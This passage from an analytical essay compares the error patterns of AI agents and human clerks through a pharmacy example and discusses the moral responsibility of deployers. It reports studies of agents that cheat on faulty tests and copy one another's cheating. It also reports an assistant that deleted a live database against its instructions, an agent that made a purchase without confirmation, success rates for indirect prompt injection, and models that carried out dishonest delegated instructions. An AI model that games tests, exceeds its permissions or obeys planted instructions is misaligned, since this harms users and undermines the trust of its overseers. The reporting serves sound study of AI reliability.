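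The people in Kelly's study took the test only once, so it provides no figure for human consistency. Experts do sometimes change their minds on harder tasks. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a programme for 751 pathologists, in which participants scored the same tumour samples twice for a protein called PD-L1. Their verdicts changed in 4.1 percent of 4,441 repeat assessments with one cut-off point and 8.6 percent with another. These were borderline judgments, very different from counting mugs. On questions about values, people may be less consistent than AI models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave consistent answers to reworded questions about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models it tested always did.

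### Random and systematic failure

Whether an agent resembles Agent A or Agent B depends partly on how much of its error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers to the same question. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. An agent that always misreads the "10" in a product's name as its strength has an error-incoherence of 0 on that product, while an agent that sends different tablets each time it sees the product has one close to 1.

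In tests of models from 2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question, the random share of a model's errors grew as it reasoned longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger versions made less random errors than the smaller ones on easy questions but tended to make more random errors on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

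If the same holds for today's agents, long and complicated jobs will produce mainly scattered errors. The 200-patient fault would be more likely in short, repetitive work such as reading labels, where the agent does the same thing every time and so repeats its errors. This is also the work firms are most likely to automate in large volumes.

### Failing at what people find easy

Kelly's study selected questions that were easy for people, requiring at least three of four human testers to solve the original question in each group. Before that filter, people did best on image questions (84 percent right) and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76 percent). Models showed the reverse order, with 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following and 83 percent on images. Across 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so types that were easier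 for people tended to be harder for models.

Misreading an image accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. In another 8 percent, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored the detail the researchers had changed. The agent that mistook "10" for the drug's strength made a similar error, since the number in a drug's name is often its strength.

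An agent is hard to judge from its successes. A manager who sees a clerk work out a child's dose from the child's weight can safely assume the clerk can count boxes. The same assumption about an agent may be wrong, so a trial full of difficult calculations could miss an important weakness in simple tasks such as counting.

The study doesn't show that models make more mistakes than people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes failure look more common than it is in ordinary use. Even so, the best models scored higher on a single try across the whole test than individual people did on the original questions, where they got 90.8 percent right. The difference in where people and models fail helps a pharmacy that has a person check its agent's work, because the person will be strongest on some of the things the agent is most likely to miss.

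### The same mistake in every copy

Ten clerks may each misunderstand something different, but ten copies of an agent run on the same model, so they share any systematic fault with each other and with the copies that other pharmacies use. Suppose 100 pharmacies each deploy Agent B. If faults occur independently at each pharmacy, the pharmacies will injure about 2,000 patients a year in total, with a standard deviation of 600. If a fault affects all of them at once, they will injure nobody in nine years out of ten and 20,000 people in the other. An insurer could absorb the losses from independent faults much more easily than those from a shared one.

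Using models from different developers has limited benefit because, when they err, they often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both erred, even if they came from different companies.

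*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of AI models is worth. If *k* voters have an average error correlation of *φ*, the effective number of votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 percent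 of the time. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of the majority of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so the models may not always have been at fault.

People share errors too. Kohli estimates, more roughly, that ten human judges are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The gap between models and people looks wider in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 questions about future events, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had erred on roughly the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing, but this evidence is weak because the comparison covered only five topics.

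These correlations matter most to a deployer that has one model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both will accept a false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

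If each model approved 10 percent of the pharmacy's wrong orders and their errors were independent, only 1 percent of the wrong orders would get past both. At a correlation of 0.36, about 4.2 percent would. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 openly available models, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which should lower the 4.2 percent to about 3.3 percent. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent by one method of reading the models' judgments and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent by another, because differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

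Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a larger group will all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended tasks, pairwise correlations understated the rate at which every model failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The pharmacy would probably do better to check its agent with a simple program that matches strengths, because there is no reason to expect such a program to make the same mistakes as a model.

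### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that see one another's work can also pick up bad habits from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code only to pass the test, which Vaid counts as cheating.

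When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, but 94 percent did when they saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in a shared record. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

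A pharmacy might run several agents that read a shared log of finished orders. If the log shows that one agent skipped the allergy check and the system released the parcel anyway, the others could start skipping it too.

Employees also copy misconduct. Vaid cites psychological research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing others break them. But the experiments on AI agents had no human group, so they can't show whether agents are more suggestible than employees. All the tasks were programming problems, and the results varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

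The spread of cheating was also easier to stop than it would be in an office. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but one honest agent's warning about the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. Within one conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely than others to cheat on a new problem (70 percent against 32 percent). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, a fresh start that a manager can't give an employee.

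### Speed, volume and the time before anyone notices

Suppose one order in 100 is for a product whose label is easy to misread, and the pharmacy ships about 20 of these a week. If one of its ten clerks misunderstands the label, she sends out about two wrong parcels a week, or about 20 in ten weeks. An agent that handles all the orders with the same misunderstanding sends out about 200 in that time.

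The clerk's mistake is also likely to be discovered sooner. When one of her patients orders a refill, another clerk will probably fill it correctly, and the patient may ask why the tablets look different. The agent sends the same wrong tablets again, so the patient sees no difference to ask about.

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to catch. Rabanser and colleagues mention two errors that a careless employee could also make: an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

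Severe failures like these are rare. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer service tests, most rule violations had low or moderate severity. The most common was a wrong charge or refund, and the newest models committed far fewer violations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes the failures of agents in general as mostly harmless, with a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something disastrous the other 1 percent could still have an excellent average.

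### Confident mistakes

A clerk who is unsure can ask the pharmacist, but an agent can do the same only if it recognises which of its answers are doubtful. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88 percent confidence on average but were right 79 percent of the time. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had answered 70 percent correctly, while models with similar accuracy were far more overconfident.

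Humans compare less well in studies of trained professionals, whose confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, hospital residents' average confidence explained only about 3 percent of the variation in their accuracy. They wanted to look something up in 59 percent of the cases they got right and 68 percent of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, interns' confidence explained 18 percent of the variation in accuracy on easy cases but only 2 percent on difficult ones. A hospital that replaces a junior doctor's judgment with an AI agent's may therefore not lose much warning of errors.

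A pharmacist also needs the agent to be less confident in the orders it gets wrong than in those it gets right. If an agent errs in 2 of every 10,000 orders and reports 99.98 percent confidence in each one, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the pharmacist decide which orders to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' average confidence had become noticeably more accurate, but that their ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved on the customer service tasks and not on the research tasks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their wrong ones. Models were more sceptical of an answer when the researchers presented it as the user's, so a pharmacy that asks its agent to double-check an order should perhaps not reveal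 that the agent prepared it.

Some models express doubt in words. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged on 39 percent of the questions they failed, Google's on 14 percent and OpenAI's on 7 percent. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether right or wrong.

### Planted instructions

Outsiders can also cause an agent's errors deliberately, by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which all 13 models proved vulnerable, with between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeding. Clerks fall for forged letters and fake phone calls too, but a forger has to deceive each clerk separately, and a clerk who becomes suspicious can warn the rest. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will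 often work on the others.

### What favours the agent

An AI agent doesn't get tired, drink or resent its employer. It would not have leaked a payroll file out of spite, as the Morrisons auditor did, and a ringing bell would not distract it. Long jobs may affect it much as tiredness affects a person, since Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors become more erratic as it takes more steps. A deployer can often deal with that by splitting the job into shorter ones. But an agent can disobey without a grudge or any other private motive, as many of Vaid's agents did when they broke an explicit rule.

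A deployer can also keep a complete record of what an agent read and did. Clerks forget, and the Swedish figures suggest that many of their errors are never recorded. The agent's record is less reliable about why it acted, because, as Vaid notes, a model's written reasoning can omit what caused its behaviour.

The uniformity that makes an agent's errors cluster also makes them easier to remedy, which is its biggest advantage. A manager who discovers that a label is misleading has to tell ten clerks and may miss one, whereas a correction to the agent reaches every copy at once. The pharmacy can test the correction by rerunning old orders and search the log for everyone who received the product. If the first complaint about Agent B's fault arrives before most of the 200 patients have opened their parcels, the pharmacy may be able to warn them in time. It has no comparable way to find 20 patients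 injured by clerks' unrelated slips.

### Which findings will date

The exact scores will probably go out of date first. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 50 percent of the question groups correctly all 16 times, and version 5.2 answered 74 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reaches 92 percent. The studies of overconfidence and random failure relied partly on models from 2025 or earlier, so their numbers may already be too pessimistic. Cheating between agents also looks fixable, since one model in Vaid's experiments resisted it completely.

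Weakness with images may last a little longer. Extra reasoning time raised the consistency of one Google model from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on images. General reliability may also improve more slowly than accuracy, as it did in the two years of model releases that Rabanser and colleagues examined.

Correlated errors are the least likely to disappear as models improve. Copies of a better model will still share its systematic faults, and Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors became more alike as accuracy rose. Better models may therefore injure fewer people while their remaining errors become more clustered. Suppose an update reduced the yearly chance of Agent B's 200-patient fault from one in ten to one in a hundred. The agent would then injure an average of two patients a year instead of 20. But it would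 also have a 95 percent chance of injuring no one in five years, so its deployer would have even less warning that the fault existed.

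## Moral responsibility when the delegate cannot be blamed

Suppose a pharmacy clerk misreads a label, and the patient who takes the tablets spends a week in hospital. The clerk can visit the patient, explain what happened and apologize sincerely. The patient can be angry with the clerk and perhaps forgive her later. An AI agent that makes the same mistake can also write an apology, but on the common view it cannot be sorry, and the patient has no good reason to be angry with it.

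According to Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022), blame not only vents anger but also shows people that they behaved badly and pushes them to do better. Today's AI systems have no grasp of moral reasons and cannot feel bad, so Goetze compares blaming one to the Persian king Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather. An engineer can correct the software so that it stops making the mistake, which is maintenance rather than blame.

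The common view that AI agents cannot be blamed may not last. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) expects people to find more reasons to blame AI agents as the agents approach human-level intelligence. For now, a firm that replaces a clerk with an AI agent removes the person who could best answer for a mistake, and it is unclear who, if anyone, bears the blame the clerk would have borne.

### Whether blame is a fixed quantity

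The clerk's share of the blame may not pass to anyone else. The Blog of the APA (2023) mentions two obvious candidates, the institution that deployed the system and the developers who built it, but says it is hard to justify giving either a particular percentage.

Damages are a fixed total. If a court values a patient's injury at $50,000 and the clerk who caused it pays nothing, either somebody else pays or the patient bears the loss. Blame is different because a second wrongdoer can add to it without reducing anyone else's. Suppose a clerk skips a scan because she wants to go home early. Now suppose she skips it because her manager told her to, although she knows it is dangerous. The manager is seriously to blame in the second case, but that doesn't make the clerk only half as much to blame as in the first.

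By the same reasoning, removing a wrongdoer can simply remove blame. Managers who chose and monitored an AI agent as well as anyone could have don't become careless because there is no clerk to share the blame. Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, goes further and denies that responsibility comes in degrees, though he thinks blame does, because people differ in how far they could control their behaviour. The matter is not settled, and Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, complains that philosophers have hardly explored partial responsibility for outcomes.

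Automation makes managers responsible for more. A good clerk notices an absurd dose even if the manual doesn't mention it. If managers automate her job, they have to find another way to catch absurd doses, and they are to blame if they don't try. That blame is for their own omission, and they would deserve it whatever the clerk might have done.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down his house is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

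His second premise is that machines that learn escape this control. He describes a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error will also make some errors however well it is designed. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly responsible for what it does. He thinks society can't realistically do without these machines and so has to deal with the gap.

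In a footnote, Matthias rejects the obvious reply that the people in charge may know how often the machine makes mistakes, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors.

The footnote seems to treat two questions as one. The pharmacy's managers don't control a particular error, because they cannot know which order the agent will misread, but they do control whether their patients are exposed to a risk of 2 in 10,000. The error rate is what they need to know to make that decision. Matthias comes close to accepting this when he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning buyers properly, but he sets this aside as a different point. It is the main point for a deployer, whose own act was to put the system into use.

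Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be tried for the crime. The programmers may have disclosed that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can in any case make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander who sent it is a better candidate, since we hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow argues that the more the weapon truly does choose, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. No one can punish the machine either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

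Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

### Denying the gap

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings that followed. They also hold responsible someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone. The learner's near-competence does not excuse that person, because it is careless to hand a dangerous task to a delegate who is not quite up to it.

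Both examples involve an adult who behaved badly, so they don't show that a careful deployer is responsible for anything. For that, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system has to reach, given its value, the cost of making it safer, and who bears the risk. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame when the bridge collapses. But if a properly built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand that flood would have done more good elsewhere.

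Their other example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose no more than 1 patient in 1,000 ought to suffer them. We would have to count cases across many patients to tell whether the drug meets that standard, because a single case can't show it. If the drug meets it, its maker is not to blame for any one patient's hallucinations. Simpson and Müller still consider the maker responsible, because it sold a product it knew could do serious harm, and they accept that it may owe compensation.

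The pharmacy's agent is more like the drug than the bridge. If an error rate of 2 per 10,000 orders were morally acceptable, the managers would be responsible for the 20 injuries a year but not to blame for them. But if a check costing $1 an order would prevent 15 of those injuries, that rate is probably too high, and managers who skip the check are to blame in the ordinary way.

A gap in blame can therefore remain, but drug makers and bridge builders have long worked with one. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no solution to the moral gap is accepted widely enough to settle it. Part of the disagreement seems to come from people looking for different things. Sparrow wants someone who deserves punishment for a particular killing, while Simpson and Müller are content with someone who answers for having run the risk. A patient given the wrong tablets mostly needs someone to answer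 for the risk.

### Responsibility without fault

Honoré argues that people are often responsible for things that were not their fault. A man who unavoidably trips a stranger has done nothing wrong, but he should still apologise, help her up and get her to a doctor if she needs one. Parents should pay for a window their child broke, even if no court would make them. Honoré counts employers who answer for their employees as another example, and he thinks businesses and states can also be responsible in this sense.

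He justifies this with a principle he calls "taking the rough with the smooth", which holds that people who control a situation that may benefit them are entitled to the gains but must also accept the risk of losses. He observes that lawyers developed this principle and that philosophers rarely mention it, though he thinks its moral force is hard to deny.

The principle fits the pharmacy well. The pharmacy keeps the wages it saves and would no doubt advertise its low error rate, so it can't dismiss the injuries as bad luck. The patients also gain something, perhaps cheaper tablets, but they have no control over the agent. The developer both controls the agent and profits from it, so the principle applies to the developer too, but it doesn't determine how the two firms should divide the burden.

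However, the principle is easiest to accept when the losses fall on the business itself, as with a bad investment. When a patient is injured, making the pharmacy bear the loss also requires the fairness argument behind enterprise risk, which is plausible but needs its own defence. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, discusses past greenhouse gas emissions, through which people blamelessly caused a problem for others who had no part in it. She observes that arguments for making blameless people pay usually appeal to existing social practices, such as strict liability. That appeal would be circular here, because the dispute is about whether to extend such a practice to AI agents.

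Vacek and Pascucci (2022), in *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility*, instead emphasise that the person who answers for another's conduct chose to enter a relation with whoever contributed to the harm. This explains why the pharmacy answers for its clerk and a rich passer-by does not. The pharmacy chose its AI agent just as freely, but Vacek and Pascucci have in mind a relation between parties who are both subject to norms, and it is doubtful that software is subject to norms as a clerk is.

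Goetze's own proposal can apply even when the delegate is not a person. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement". The parents did so much to shape how the child behaves that it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins, and this gives them reason to take on duties much like a wrongdoer's.

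Goetze applies this mainly to the professionals who build AI systems, but also to those who deploy them. A deployer decides where the system works and so what inputs it receives. When the system causes harm, the people entangled with it should apologise, explain what happened and make amends, even if none of them is to blame. They may also take some credit when it does well.

The account is less convincing about how strong these duties are. Goetze says they grow stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity, which is why a parent owes more for a child than a citizen owes for a state. Applied to firms, this would mean that a supermarket with a small pharmacy counter owes an injured patient less than a specialist pharmacy does for the same injury from the same tablets. A better measure would be what each business undertook to do for her. Goetze's remarks about professional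 roles lend some support to this, since looking after the people who take the medicines is part of a pharmacist's job.

These views differ about a clinic whose records supplier switched on an AI agent in a routine update without asking. On Vacek and Pascucci's account, the clinic has a fair excuse because it never chose the relation. Honoré would be less sympathetic, since he thinks society can impose responsibilities on people who did not choose them. Goetze could say that the clinic's staff are still the patient's clinicians. The last two views seem closer to what the patient could reasonably expect, because she trusted the clinic and had never heard of the supplier. The clinic loses its excuse anyway once it knows about the agent and leaves it running.

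### Two careful pharmacies and one injury

Suppose two village pharmacies each fill 1,000 orders a year with the same AI agent. They ran the same tests and use the same checks, and the agent makes 2 harmful errors per 10,000 orders. As in the earlier village example, each pharmacy has about an 18 percent chance of injuring someone in a given year. If the errors are independent, there is about a 30 percent chance that exactly one pharmacy will injure someone that year.

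If blame should depend only on what a person could control, as many people believe, then the two pharmacies deserve the same blame, and none if both were careful. Yet it would be odd if both managers felt the same way about the year. Goetze recalls the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We feel sorry for the driver, but we also think he has a special relation to the death that a bystander doesn't share.

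The unlucky manager is in a similar position. If she heard about the injury and said only that the agent was performing within its expected error rate, we would think badly of her. One reason is that she would be excusing the pharmacy before investigating whether it was at fault. Another is that the injured person is her patient, and that remains true even if an inquiry later clears her.

Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, distinguishes how luck affects blame from how it affects repair. His example for blame comes from Thomas Nagel. Somebody carelessly leaves a bath running with a baby in it. If the baby drowns, he has done something awful, and if not, he has merely been careless. For repair, Keating quotes a story by Jeremy Waldron about two equally careless drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on. Fate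 hits a motorcyclist, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and the $5 million claim is enough to bankrupt Fate.

For the careful pharmacies, luck affects only repair. Strict liability can make a careful pharmacy pay, and Nagel called it an irrational moral position. Keating disagrees because strict liability makes people answer for what their own activity causes, not for fate alone. He also thinks it can reduce the effect of luck by charging the cost of accidents to an activity as a whole instead of to whoever happened to cause them. If an average injury costs $10,000, each village pharmacy could pay an insurer about $2,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs. Without insurance, it would pay nothing in most years and at least one full claim in a bad one.

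Insurance can't spread the duty to apologize the way it spreads the cost of compensation. An insurer can pay the patient's hospital bill, but she wants the apology to come from the pharmacy that gave her the tablets.

The lucky pharmacy should also check its own orders once it hears about the injury, because it runs the same agent and may well have the same fault. If it doesn't, and the fault then injures one of its patients, it can no longer attribute the injury to bad luck.

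### What a blameless principal still owes

Whether the managers are to blame depends on what they did before the injury, but they can owe an explanation, an apology and repair because somebody in their care was injured. In *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, Adams (2014) asks how a person should act given their relation to an outcome. The answer need not imply that the person deserves blame or punishment.

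An explanation should tell the patient what the agent read, what it sent, why the pharmacy trusted it with this job and what has changed since. A clerk could add what she was thinking at the time. An AI agent's account of its own reasoning is less reliable, so the managers have to investigate more themselves.

The apology should come from a person. An apology the agent wrote would probably make things worse, because it would suggest that nobody at the pharmacy had time for the patient. A manager who took every reasonable precaution can't honestly say she was careless, but she can say that the pharmacy chose to use this system, that the system hurt the patient, and that she is sorry. Honoré thinks a blameless person may sometimes owe only an acknowledgment and an apology.

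It would hardly be enough here. The patient needs the right tablets and help with her bills, and other patients who received the same product need a warning. The managers can begin all of this on the first day, before anyone knows whether they were at fault. If it later turns out that they skipped an easy check, they owe her that admission too.

It helps to decide in advance who will do these things. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous military robots do. A pharmacy could ask its chief pharmacist to do the same for its agent. Patients would then know whom to ask for, and the chief pharmacist would have good reason to ask awkward questions before the agent started work.

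Signing such a document can't make her blameworthy, though, because if she was careful, she has done nothing wrong. A firm could also abuse the idea by choosing a junior employee to take the criticism. Champagne and Tonkens require the person to have high standing, which partly guards against this. A firm should add the requirement that whoever accepts the responsibility be able to switch the agent off.

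### Whether choosing such a delegate wrongs the patient

Sparrow thinks that using a delegate nobody can answer for may be wrong in itself. He argues that even an enemy in war is owed the respect of having someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. Without that, we treat our enemies "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result and would rule them out even if they were accurate.

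The same is hard to believe of pharmacies, because automation would then wrong every patient, including those who got the right tablets. Sparrow is writing about decisions to kill, whereas a wrong dose is an accident. Pharmacies also use scales and tablet counters, which nobody can blame either, and patients don't feel insulted by them.

The objection has more force when the agent makes a judgment about a person. Suppose it refuses to dispense a patient's painkillers because her prescription history suggests abuse. She is entitled to reasons, and to somebody who can listen to her and change the decision. The pharmacy could mostly answer this complaint by having a pharmacist hear appeals. Matching a box to a prescription involves no such judgment, so a patient has less reason to care who or what does it.

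Keeping a delegate that people can blame may also lead to more harm. In the running example, insisting on clerks for this reason would mean 20 more injuries a year. Before knowing who would be hurt, most patients would presumably prefer the lower risk. Simpson and Müller make a similar argument about villagers who live below a new dam. The dam adds the danger of a collapse, but the villagers still gain if their overall risk of drowning falls.

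Simpson and Müller set two conditions for exposing civilians to autonomous weapons. The risk must be lower than it would be with an all-human army and as low as the technology allows. The second condition is stricter than the Hand formula, and may be too strict for a pharmacy, which could always add one more check.

The first condition is more useful, but it must hold for each group of patients, not only on average. Simpson and Müller discuss a case from the philosopher James Lenman in which one safety policy leads to 20 expected deaths and another to 11. The second policy lowers the total by raising the risk for a million people, so many would object to it. The same could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose the clerks err in 4 of every 10,000 orders of every kind, while the agent errs in 1 of every 10,000 electronic orders and 11 of every 10,000 handwritten ones.

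| Who fills the orders | Injuries from 90,000 electronic orders | Injuries from 10,000 handwritten orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks fill everything | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| The agent fills everything | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| The agent fills electronic orders, clerks fill handwritten ones | 9 | 4 | 13 |

If the agent fills everything, total injuries halve, but the risk for patients with handwritten prescriptions nearly triples. These patients have a real complaint, especially since the third arrangement protects them and injures fewer people overall. But their complaint is about how the pharmacy distributed the risk, and they could make the same one if it had given all the handwritten prescriptions to its worst clerk.

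The absence of blame is itself a problem when a principal chooses a delegate to avoid it. Suppose a health insurer's staff hate refusing treatment to sick people and feel ashamed of it, so the insurer has an AI agent, which nobody can shame, send the refusals instead. A firm that automates for this reason wrongs the people it refuses, even if each refusal is correct under its rules, because it has arranged things so that no one has to face them. *Guilty Artificial Minds* predicts that disputes about blame will become harder as people more often shift blame onto artificial agents.

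### How people judge, and how they behave

Most people will react to an AI agent's mistake without applying a theory of responsibility. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI that advises on bail, reports that in earlier experiments people were willing to hold AI systems responsible, though to a lesser extent than they do humans.

People may go easier on the firm too. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) told participants, including online volunteers and technology workers, about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had. The main reason seemed to be that they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced.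 They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) also found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm than after the same error by a human. This difference shrank when the algorithm seemed more human, for instance because it had a name or learned from data. On that evidence, a chatty AI agent with a friendly name might protect its deployer from negative reactions less than a plain one would.

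When a person and a machine share the work, the person may get most of the blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When only one had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had erred, they blamed the machine less. A pharmacist who approves an agent's wrong order could face the same reaction, even if her managers had given her too many orders to check.

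These experiments measure how people react to short invented stories, and many people can share a mistaken reaction. Bigman's participants had a sensible reason to judge the algorithm less harshly than a prejudiced recruiter. But the blame each company deserves depends on how it chose and supervised its delegate. The company with the algorithm might have failed to test it, and the algorithm's lack of prejudice does not excuse that failure. If participants excused the company because its delegate meant no harm, they judged it on the wrong evidence. They might also have been too hard on the company with the prejudiced recruiter, which may have had no way of knowing about his prejudice.

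The findings are better evidence of how much blame firms can expect than of how much they deserve. If customers and jurors are less angry about an AI agent's mistakes than about an employee's, a deployer will face less pressure to prevent them.

Delegating to AI can also make principals less honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 percent stayed honest. Such a goal let them get the machine to cheat without telling it to. Language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest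 instructions.

Lying about dice for small sums is very different from running a pharmacy, but a pharmacy manager could easily do something similar. She might tell the AI agent to ship as many orders as possible and never ask how it does so. If the agent then starts to skip allergy checks, she can truthfully say that she didn't ask for that and didn't know about it. She is still to blame for choosing to give vague instructions and choosing not to check what the agent did. If responsibility required control over each thing the agent did, she would become less responsible by making her instructions vaguer.

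## Arguments for and against stricter duties on deployers

People who want deployers of AI agents to owe more than employers do usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. An AI agent's errors tend to cluster, and they can be hard to detect before they have hurt many people.
2. Nobody can deter an AI agent by threatening to punish it.
3. The deployer decides how much work to give the agent, and keeps the profit.
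4. The people it injures cannot easily prove that anyone was at fault.
5. So the deployer should owe them more than an employer owes the people its employees injure.

Each of the four premises is at least partly true. But "more" could mean more care, liability without fault, a lighter burden of proof or heavier blame, and the premises don't all support the same one.

### Clustered errors

Copies of an agent share its faults, so one fault can injure many patients before anybody finds it. Suppose a pharmacy fills about 2,000 orders a week, and an update makes its agent send a harmful dose in 1 of every 100. If the pharmacy switches every order to the new version at once and needs two weeks of complaints to notice the fault, about 40 patients will be hurt. The most useful response is to limit how far a fault can spread.

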